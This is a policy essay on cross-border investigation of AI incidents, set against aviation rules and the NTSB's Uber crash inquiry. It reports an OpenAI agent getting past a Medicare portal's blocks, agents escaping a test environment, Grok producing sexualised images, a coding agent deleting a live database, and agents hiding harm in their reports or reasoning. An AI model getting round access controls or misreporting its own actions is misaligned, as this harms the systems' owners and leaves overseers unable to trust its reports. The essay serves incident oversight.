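An AI incident can involve a model trained in one country, running in another and doing harm in several more. Asking where such an event happened raises three separate problems: noticing that something has happened, deciding where it begins and ends, and naming a country to lead the inquiry. Two cases from 2026 help to separate them. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal, and nobody in Australia knew for almost three months. Around the turn of the year, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people in public view, and regulators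 in several countries reacted within weeks, each under its own law.

### Accidents outside any country's territory

France led the Air France 447 inquiry as State of Registry because the crash happened in international waters. ICAO applies the same rule whenever the location "cannot definitely be established as being in the territory of any State", including when nobody can tell which side of a border the aircraft came down on. The countries nearest to an accident in international waters must give what help they can, a duty that ICAO added in 1994. If the State of Registry does nothing, the other countries may ask to take over in the same order as on land.

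The rule works because every airliner has one State of Registry. The Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to be on two national registers at once. If an aircraft belongs to an international agency and is on no national register, ICAO's provisions make the agency's member countries share the duties of a State of Registry. Investigators therefore don't need a location if something else identifies a responsible government.

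AI models have no register of this kind, but several facts about a model could take its place.

| Possible substitute for the register | Medicare portal | Grok images |
|---|---|---|
| Country of the developer | United States | United States |
| Country of the company that runs or offers the system | United States | United States, or Ireland for X's European business |
| Country of the data centre | Probably known only to OpenAI | Could change from one request to the next |
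| Country of the person who gave the instruction | Probably the United States, since this was an internal test | Every country where users asked for such images |

The developer's country is the best substitute for the place where an event happened. It stays the same throughout an incident, and anyone can find it out for a well-known commercial model. The data centres and users involved can be in many countries, or in countries that outsiders cannot identify.

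However, the victim of an AI agent may not know whose agent it is, and Hugging Face did not know in July. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that governments require more reliable attribution of agents. Until they do, the developer's country can lead an investigation only after somebody has identified the developer.

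### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by a government agency called Services Australia. Researchers use one of the agency's websites, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, to look up aggregated figures. In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test in which an agent had to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the blocks and read non-public files.

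OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident unacceptable. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the incident may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

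In November, the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published by the Australian Computer Society, uses them to reconstruct the early sequence of events. The table adds later events and shows how many days after the intrusion each one happened.

| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since access |
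|---|---|---|
| 19 June, between 4 and 5 am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
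| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |
| 6 October | A parliamentary committee questions AI companies | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations | 144 |

The notice came 83 days after the access, counted in either US or Australian time. Most news reports date the access to 18 June and the notice to 10 September, which makes 84 days, but the first is a US date and the second an Australian one. It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in. The one-day difference hardly matters here, but an investigator matching one company's logs with another's would have to get it right.

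For the first 54 days, or possibly slightly fewer, neither OpenAI nor the government knew about the intrusion. OpenAI found it while reviewing what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", a review it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Without that earlier and much more visible incident, the Medicare intrusion might never have been discovered. Albanese asked why the government's own systems had not detected it.

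OpenAI then knew about the incident for 29 days before Australia did. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the notice arrived. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the incident by then.

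OpenAI's email went to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours. Another week passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. OpenAI sent the email to a poor choice of address, but the Australian government was also slow to recognise what it had received.

### What Australia could compel

There was little doubt that the Medicare portal event happened in Australia. The portal belonged to the Australian government, so officials could examine the system without anyone's permission. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, helped with the forensic work. If Annex 13 had applied, Australia would have been the State of Occurrence and would have led the investigation.

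OpenAI held the evidence about the agent, including its instructions, the record of its actions, and whatever could explain why it kept going after the portal refused it. OpenAI offered a briefing and "supporting evidence" in its first email and later said that it was providing technical information. There is no sign that it refused anything. But OpenAI supplied this material to Australia voluntarily, and no international rule obliged the US government to help.

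Countries usually compel evidence through a criminal investigation, and Australia did not open one. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report. The same report states that the agent broke no current law. No court has ruled on that, and the government's interest in changing the criminal law suggests at least some doubt about whether existing offences cover what the agent did.

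Companies had no clear duty to report such an incident either. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that reporting was at their own discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to *أستراليا تفرض رقابة مشددة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بعد اختراق حكومي*, an article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

The main result so far is a set of plans. The prime minister's department carried out a rapid review with five other Australian bodies, which are listed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One of them was Services Australia, whose failure to notice the intrusion was among the matters in question. Annex 13's rule on independence would not have allowed it to take part. The government published the 18 recommendations but not the findings, apparently for national security reasons, so other countries with similar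 portals don't have the facts behind the recommendations.

The government says it will create an AI safety regulator and pass legislation in 2027. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" report cyber security incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, presents the reporting duty as a firm intention, but the recommendation itself is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no duty and sets no start date. If an agent got into another portal tomorrow, Australia would still depend on the developer to report it voluntarily.

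### When a developer has to report

Some places have reporting rules, but these do not reliably cover incidents like this one. California requires developers to report certain incidents, but its officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about that attack, but European rules do not require an independent investigation after such a notice or require developers to share the lessons with one another.

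GovAI also observes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. Voluntary disclosure can come late. In September, OpenAI acknowledged another episode, which it called the "wiki incident", only after Reuters had reported on it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company as saying the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting unintended behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment.

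GovAI recommends extending the mandatory rules to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Medicare case shows why both extensions matter. The agent did little damage, so a threshold based on actual harm would probably exclude the case. OpenAI was running the agent in an internal test, so a rule limited to products on the market would probably exclude it too.

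In aviation, an event counts as a serious incident if there was a high probability of an accident, whether or not anyone was hurt. Two airliners that nearly collide leave no wreckage, and people on the ground may see nothing. Aviation has the same difficulty as AI with these events, and its rules depend on crews, airlines and controllers to report them. ICAO added rules for notifying and investigating serious incidents only in 1994, 43 years after the first edition of Annex 13. In 2001 it strengthened the provisions on mandatory reporting and added others on voluntary reporting without punishment. Because aviation had similar gaps for decades, the current gaps in AI reporting are weak evidence that AI is a special case.

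Annex 13 also covers a situation much like that of Services Australia, in which the State of Occurrence does not know about a serious incident. The State of Registry or the State of the Operator must then inform it. They may not delay the notice because details are missing, so "validating and investigating the facts" would not excuse a delay of 29 days. ICAO publishes the addresses of the investigation authorities, and a notice begins with a standard code for an accident or incident, so an official who receives one is unlikely to mistake it for a tip from the public.

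If Australia had required developers to notify a designated office within three days of discovering an incident, the notice would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, because OpenAI had recorded this incident by 12 August. The requirement would not have shortened the 54 days before that. A reporting duty helps only once somebody has noticed an incident, so developers would also have to check their agents' logs routinely. This is possible but expensive. OpenAI's review of past activity covers 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. Checking new logs as they arrive should be easier than searching through a backlog.

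The problem of noticing an incident can be solved when a developer runs its own agents. A duty to report would have brought Australia into the case weeks earlier, and developers and at least one government have said they want such a duty. An amnesty or reduced penalty for prompt reports would probably help. GovAI suggests piloting such protection, and Australia's plans are expected to include some. Such protection would matter more if Australia also adopts the offence its review proposes, failing to prevent a model from doing harm, because a company that faces prosecution for what it discloses has less reason to look closely at its own logs.

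### Grok's images and the separate inquiries

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them or put them in a sexualised pose. Grok often complied and posted the result publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, citing the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

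The Grok images came to light without a reporting duty. Researchers at AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week of 25 December to 1 January. They found that 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and about 2 per cent of those people appeared to be 18 or younger, as judged by another AI model. By 5 January Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, had written to X and given it four days to explain itself. Ofcom then opened a formal investigation, which Computer Weekly describes in *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

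The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, opened its own inquiry on 3 February. Reuters' *UK privacy watchdog launches investigation into Grok* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers xAI and the Dublin company responsible for X users' data in Europe. PetaPixel's *UK Regulators Open Investigation into X's Grok Amid Nudify Scandal* (2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok in January.

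| Authority | Legal basis or stated ground | Main question | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Online Safety Act | Did X protect people in the UK from illegal content? | No decision reported by mid-October |
| ICO | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Did the companies use personal data lawfully, with adequate safeguards? | Under investigation in February |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Did X identify and reduce the risks of its service? | No outcome by 3 December |
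| Indonesia | Inadequate safeguards against non-consensual sexual images | Should Grok remain available? | Block lifted by early February, after X promised better compliance |
| Malaysia | Inadequate safeguards against non-consensual sexual images | Should Grok remain available? | Temporary block in January |

Ofcom's position in the table is based on The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which mentions the Grok inquiry but gives no result. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's market value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. PetaPixel described the political reaction in the United States in January as more limited. Senator Ted Cruz called for the images to be taken down but said he was encouraged by X's response.

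There is little sign that these authorities pooled their evidence. City AM's *ICO opens probe into Elon Musk’s Grok AI over sexualised content* reports that the ICO said it was "working closely with Ofcom" and with regulators abroad. That could mean anything from exchanging documents to occasional phone calls. No regulator had a right to see what another had collected, whereas an accredited representative in a crash investigation would have that right.

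The authorities investigated Grok separately because each had its own law to enforce, not because they disagreed about the harm. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that making child sexual abuse material is illegal "pretty much everywhere on Earth". The authorities were looking for breaches of the law, whereas safety investigators would have asked why Grok produced the images, which safeguards failed or were missing, and whether other companies' models had the same weakness. A safety investigation could have run alongside the legal ones, as it does after an air crash.

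### Where an event begins and ends

Setting the limits of an event looks easier in aviation than it is, because ICAO's definitions already set them. For an aircraft with people on board, an accident has to happen between the time the first person boards intending to fly and the time the last such person leaves. An injury counts as serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours, starting within seven days of the injury. Small dents and punctures in the aircraft's skin do not count as accident damage. Governments chose these limits as reasonable cut-offs because they needed to know when their duties began, and did not discover them by studying crashes.

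OpenAI found more sites as it kept investigating the Medicare incident. In September, the government named three other Australian sites that the company's agents had visited. Marles said those visits appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the documents released in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before turning to the Medicare portal.

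By early October OpenAI had disclosed that agents had also hacked a New South Wales government website in June and seen historical non-public data. It had notified more than 100 organisations, though not all had necessarily been broken into, and expected to find more. Investigators could treat these as separate incidents or as one pattern of behaviour. Air crash investigators face a similar choice when several aircraft of the same type have the same fault, and they usually investigate each accident separately while looking for the common cause. Because so many of the AI cases involve one developer, a single inquiry into the behaviour would make more sense.

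The Grok event is harder to date because it was not a single act. X changed the service while the harm continued, at first by limiting image generation to paying subscribers. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that in June, months after xAI had promised improvements, an investigation found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on its platform. One could date the end of the event to the first restriction, the last new image or the removal of the last old one.

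Even the product at fault was open to dispute. The UK's ICO is investigating both X and xAI, while Ofcom said in February that it was not investigating xAI at that point. X had filed three annual risk reports with the EU without mentioning Grok. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that Grok belonged in those reports because it was either part of X or a related system. If she is right, the way X defined its own service kept the regulator from seeing the risk.

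A definition could settle most of this. It might count all harm from the same behaviour in the same product as one incident, starting with the first known case and ending when the developer has shown that the behaviour has stopped. Some cases would still be borderline, as they are in aviation. But the definition would only have to establish that there was something to investigate, because the investigating authority could then set the scope, as it does after a crash.

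The larger difficulty is that the developer holds most of the information needed to draw the boundary. Australia learned about the New South Wales website because OpenAI searched its own records and told people. Investigators would need the right to order further searches and to check how the developer carried them out. This does not seem unrealistic, since several authorities can already demand records from companies under their jurisdiction. The difficulty of bounding an event can therefore be overcome, but only if investigators have access to the logs.

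### Which country would lead

In the Medicare case, aviation's usual rule would have worked unchanged. The target was an Australian system, and Australia had every reason to investigate. The rule would also have worked if the agent had belonged to an unknown person running an open-weight model. Australia would still have known that the portal was its own, though it would have had less to investigate with.

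The Grok case fits neither of aviation's rules. The State of Registry leads the investigation when an accident has happened in no country, whereas the images did harm in many countries at once. A government gives up no authority over its own territory when it lets another country investigate a crash on the high seas, but letting the United States lead on Grok would have meant relying on a foreign government to investigate harm to people at home. The US government had also shown little urgency, and Vergnolle describes the US administration putting intense pressure on Europe to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly.

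There is some reason for optimism, though, because a country can obtain evidence about an event that happened elsewhere. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that in January the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission could do so, even though the harm was scattered across the world, because X offers its service in the EU and is subject to EU law. Australia had no comparable power over OpenAI's evidence, although the event there had a definite location. Where a developer does business may matter more to an investigation than where the harm occurred.

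This power has not yet produced an answer. On 3 December the Commission's inquiry was still open, and the preservation order was due to expire in four weeks unless the Commission extended it. The inquiry is also into whether X broke European law, and Indonesian and Australian investigators have no right to take part.

The gap over naming a lead country is bridgeable in the narrow sense that governments could agree on an order of priority in advance, as they did for aircraft. They would give up relatively little if the safety investigation left national prosecutions and fines alone. There is less evidence that they would agree to this than to reporting duties, because aviation has no close precedent for harm in dozens of countries at once. The agreement would also need a way to deal with a lead country that did nothing. Under Annex 13, the next country in line can take over, which would have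 helped only partly in the Grok case. That country could have collected the images and questioned X's local companies, but it would have needed American help or xAI's consent to find out how the model had been trained and who had decided on its safeguards.

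## Explaining the failure in the Uber crash and in general-purpose models

With complete logs and an agreed lead country, investigators could establish what an AI system did, but they would still have to explain why it did it. Air crash investigators have decades of knowledge to draw on for this, and people who study AI failures have far less. However, one American investigation shows that an accident board can explain a failure in a system with machine-learned parts, meaning parts whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of rules written by programmers.

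### What air crash investigators can draw on

Ice in the airspeed probes started the sequence that brought down Air France 447, and engineers already knew a good deal about such probes. Regulators approve an airliner against written specifications that state what each part must do and under what conditions. The BEA could therefore check whether the probes had met their specification and whether the specification covered the icing conditions that night. It could also look up earlier cases of iced probes. The stall that followed is one of the oldest known failures in flying, and engineers can reproduce it in a wind tunnel or simulator.

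Investigators also share names for types of accident. "Controlled flight into terrain", for example, means that a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground or water. Shared names help an analyst collect similar accidents from many countries and several decades and see which remedies reduced them.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which is used in aviation to classify human error. It sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. If a pilot misreads an instrument, the misreading is the unsafe act. Tiredness may be the precondition, a badly planned roster the unsafe supervision, and pressure to cut costs the organisational influence.

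### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the car by fitting its own driving system to a Volvo XC90, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates air crashes and some road accidents, investigated this one. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's records.

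| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it predicted she would go | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Radar detects her about 107 metres ahead |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | |
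| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The car comes out of a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two predictions | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | It is too late to steer around her, and a one-second braking delay begins |
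| About 1 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | The delay ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | | | The operator takes the wheel at 63 km/h (39 mph) |

The changes of classification delayed the prediction of a collision because Uber had designed its motion-prediction software to discard an object's earlier positions whenever its classification changed, and to treat the object as new. The software assumed that an unknown object was standing still, and that a vehicle or bicycle with a steady classification was travelling along its lane. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. The sensors had therefore been detecting her for more than four seconds before the software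 predicted a collision.

Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second when avoiding a collision would take harder or more abrupt braking than its limits allowed. This gave the software time to rule out a false alarm, or the operator time to take over, but the software didn't warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

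A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that full braking from the start of the delay would probably not have prevented the impact, but would have made the car much slower when it hit. When the delay began, the car was travelling at about 19.3 metres per second (70 km/h), about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police found that it could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so the car needed 19.3² / (2 × 9), or about 21 metres, to stop. That is only about a metre less than the distance available, and brakes take a fraction of a second to build up force. Uber's software could not have braked that hard, because Uber had limited it to 0.71 g.

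An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. The car's actual operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, and glanced that way 23 times in the last three minutes.

### How the NTSB tested its explanation

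The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's records showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and the streaming records covered the whole trip.

The video evidence was misleading too. In the dashboard camera footage, Herzberg comes into view only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four nights later, police recreated the scene with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle. A colleague driving the same car could see her when the car was 194 metres from the point of impact.

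Other tests changed the car. Volvo's emergency braking was off that night, because both companies thought it would interfere with Uber's system. Volvo simulated the crash with it switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a track with a motorised dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber simulated the crash with its revised software and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

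In November 2019, 20 months after the crash, the NTSB adopted 19 findings. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, supervising operators ineffectively and failing to address automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. It attributed all three failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

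Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the company trained operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, yet its software made little allowance for them.

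The NTSB never established why the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. In one passage it blames the lack of any provision for people crossing away from crosswalks, and in another it says that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. Classification is usually the part of a driving system that depends most on machine learning. The NTSB treated classification errors as something Uber should have expected and guarded against.

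Several things made the investigation easier. The car had a single task, and nobody disputes that it should avoid pedestrians. Its records contained each classification and predicted path in terms people could understand. Uber's engineers had written the rules that turned a wrong classification into a collision, so they could explain them. Investigators could use the laws of motion to calculate what would have happened if someone had braked earlier.

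Uber and Volvo also cooperated as official parties to the investigation. Volvo's separate recorders confirmed the car's speed and movements, but only Uber had the record of the classifications. The NTSB therefore relied on Uber, the developer, for its most important evidence about the software, as investigators of an AI incident would. Formally, the investigation was purely American, but it also used a simulation by Volvo, a Swedish company, and a test by a British laboratory.

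### What changes with a general-purpose model

General-purpose models have no comparable specification. Developers publish principles for their models' behaviour, but nobody can write down the correct response to every possible request. So investigators may have to decide whether a response was a fault before they look for its cause.

The possible causes are also more widely spread. Ezell and colleagues adapt aviation's approach to human error and look for causes in three places. Some are in the system, including its training data, training methods, standing instructions and supporting software. Others are in the context, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page with malicious text. The rest are errors in how the agent understands its situation and decides what to do. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025) adds coordination failures between agents and recommends comparing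 the records of successful and failed runs.

Two incidents from 2025 that Ezell and colleagues describe show that how hard a failure is to explain depends on where its cause lies. In May, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. In April, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Although OpenAI had all the records, it could say only that several changes to its training, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part in tipping the scales". Anyone with access to a system prompt can read it, remove the suspect line and see what happens, but testing a suspicion about training can mean retraining the model without the suspected ingredient.

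AI also lacks a shared vocabulary for incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no standard classification of AI incidents and no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, while California's law also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer and raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if it causes no harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

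Comparable reports are starting to accumulate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving agents, disclosed between 2022 and 2026, and labels each one's mechanism and outcome. Kumar and colleagues built it because general databases rarely record the mechanism. But most public reports still leave out the sensitive material that would explain an incident, such as the agent's reasoning text.

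### How many replays it takes

Many aircraft faults recur when engineers recreate the conditions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so identical instructions can lead to different actions. Suppose that an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000. Each replay has a 0.999 probability of missing the behaviour, and *n* replays all miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, that probability has to fall to 0.05:

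*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994

Investigators would therefore need about 3,000 replays. The behaviour matters even though it is rare, because a developer that runs a million such tasks a day would see it about 1,000 times.

To show what caused the behaviour, investigators need replays without the suspected cause as well as replays with it. Suppose they run equal numbers of each and get five harmful runs, all in replays that included the suspected cause. If it had no effect, all five would fall in that group only once in 32 times (about 3 per cent), so this result would be reasonable evidence that it contributed. If removing the cause stops the behaviour completely, investigators would need about 6,700 replays of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of getting five harmful runs.

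That is feasible for a short task, but not for an event like the attack on Hugging Face. The attack involved some 1,200 agents, so even 3,000 replays would require 3.6 million agent runs.

Good logs can make the problem much smaller when a behaviour is rare only because the situation that triggers it is rare. Suppose one run in 500 leads the agent into such a situation, and it then does harm half the time. The overall rate is still one in 1,000. But if the logs preserve the agent's full input at that moment, investigators can restart it from there, and five replays would give them a 97 per cent chance of seeing the harm.

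### Rebuilding reported incidents

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) run tests of this kind on 96 publicly reported incidents. They use AI agents to build two simulations of each incident, one with the reported cause and one without it. They then run current models several times in each.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. In the simulation, current models deleted the live records in about half of the runs. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the records survived all 15 runs. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash used the same logic, changing the braking system and checking whether the car still hit Herzberg.

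Across all the simulations, five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, and in at most 1 per cent when the blamed cause was missing. Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89 per cent of their 108 simulations, but the five current models reproduced it in 57 simulations in the main runs, and only 32 met the team's statistical standard. The other successes came from older or weaker models, or from simulations the team revised after they failed.

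One of the simulations is based on the Medicare portal incident. The models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and never did so in 30 control runs. This suggests that current models will readily use such a sign-in, but only OpenAI's logs could show whether its agent did.

The team could recreate only the beginning of the attack on Hugging Face. They ran 70 agents and gave 35 of them tasks they could not finish. When a line in a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for help on it. When the line listed a read-only page instead, no agent posted anything. The team could not recreate the escape from the test environment because it depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's infrastructure, which an offline simulation cannot reproduce.

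Wang and colleagues also tried to explain individual harmful runs. They restarted 208 of them just before the first harmful step and changed one thing at a time, for example by adding a warning or removing pressure from the task. In 118 runs, at least one change cut the rate of harm by half or more. In 62 of those, several changes each had this effect, which suggests that agent incidents, like the Tempe crash, often have several causes.

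Only 14 of the 208 runs were slips that the same model seldom repeated. That is encouraging for investigators, although the behaviours studied were fairly common to begin with. In another 42 runs, the model did harm in at least four of five restarts, and no change made much difference, even a warning right before the harmful step. The explanation in those cases presumably lies in the model and its training, which investigators cannot examine with this method.

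The team never reproduced 12 of the simulated incidents. For seven of these, the reports described the harmful command but gave little detail about what led up to it. Public reports rarely include the model's version, its standing instructions or the earlier conversation. To check the method, the team had another AI model independently rebuild 11 incidents from the same records. The two reconstructions agreed in only six of the 11 on whether the harm recurred and the controls stayed free of it. National teams working from public reports could disagree just as easily. Access to the developer's logs would remove much of the guesswork for all of them.

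### What a model's stated reasoning is worth

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can be valuable evidence. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat on a coding evaluation by skipping tests. METR and Redwood's account of the attack on Hugging Face also relied heavily on such text and changed as OpenAI released more of it.

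A model's stated reasoning can also leave out what mattered most to its answer. Researchers have tested this by giving models hints to the answer and checking whether their reasoning mentions them. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues found that models trained by trial and reward to reason acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. That figure may not apply to any particular incident. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that different ways of measuring how well stated reasoning matches the actual process give different results on the same data, and that the match varies by model and task.

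Agents' reports on their own work have similar problems. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. Another model checked 164 harmful runs and found none in which the agent mentioned the danger before acting, although in 64 of them the agent had already read something that revealed it. Such omissions may not be deliberate, and the text alone is not enough to tell.

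Interpretability researchers try to trace the computation inside a model rather than rely on what it writes. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this with its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In some cases, the model had made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, and the tracing showed that its actual computation was different. Interpretability can therefore expose a false explanation. But Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small model from 2024, and tracing one of its answers is far simpler than explaining days of work by hundreds of agents. For now, investigators could use these methods to check a particular explanation, but probably not to find one.

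*Position* (2026) describes a more practical check. If a model cites a fact as decisive in its reasoning, researchers can change that fact and run the model again. The explanation gains support if the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. Investigators could treat stated reasoning like a witness statement, as a source of leads to check against other evidence. The NTSB did this with the Uber operator, whose account of using the tablet did not match the tablet's records.

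Investigators would also need to know how the developer had trained the model to reason. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. If a model had been trained this way, a transcript with no suspicious reasoning would be weaker evidence that it had not misbehaved.

### Useful findings without a full explanation

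A sceptic could argue that none of this identifies the real cause. If nobody can explain why training gave a model a particular tendency, a joint investigation might seem to offer little to the governments that take part.

The NTSB could not say why Uber's software kept changing its classification either, and none of its six recommendations depended on knowing. It recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system. It urged Arizona to require a risk management plan from anyone who wanted to test self-driving cars, and to have experts review the plan before granting a permit. It asked the federal road safety regulator to make safety self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. It also asked an association of motor vehicle authorities to encourage other states to require the same plan and review.

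After AI incidents, investigators could ask similar questions, such as why OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents could reach a shared system, who received the alerts in June and early July, and who decided which websites the Medicare agent could visit. They would find the answers in ordinary company records and staff interviews. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the quality of its safeguards from their inquiry, so they lacked the authority to investigate it, not the scientific means.

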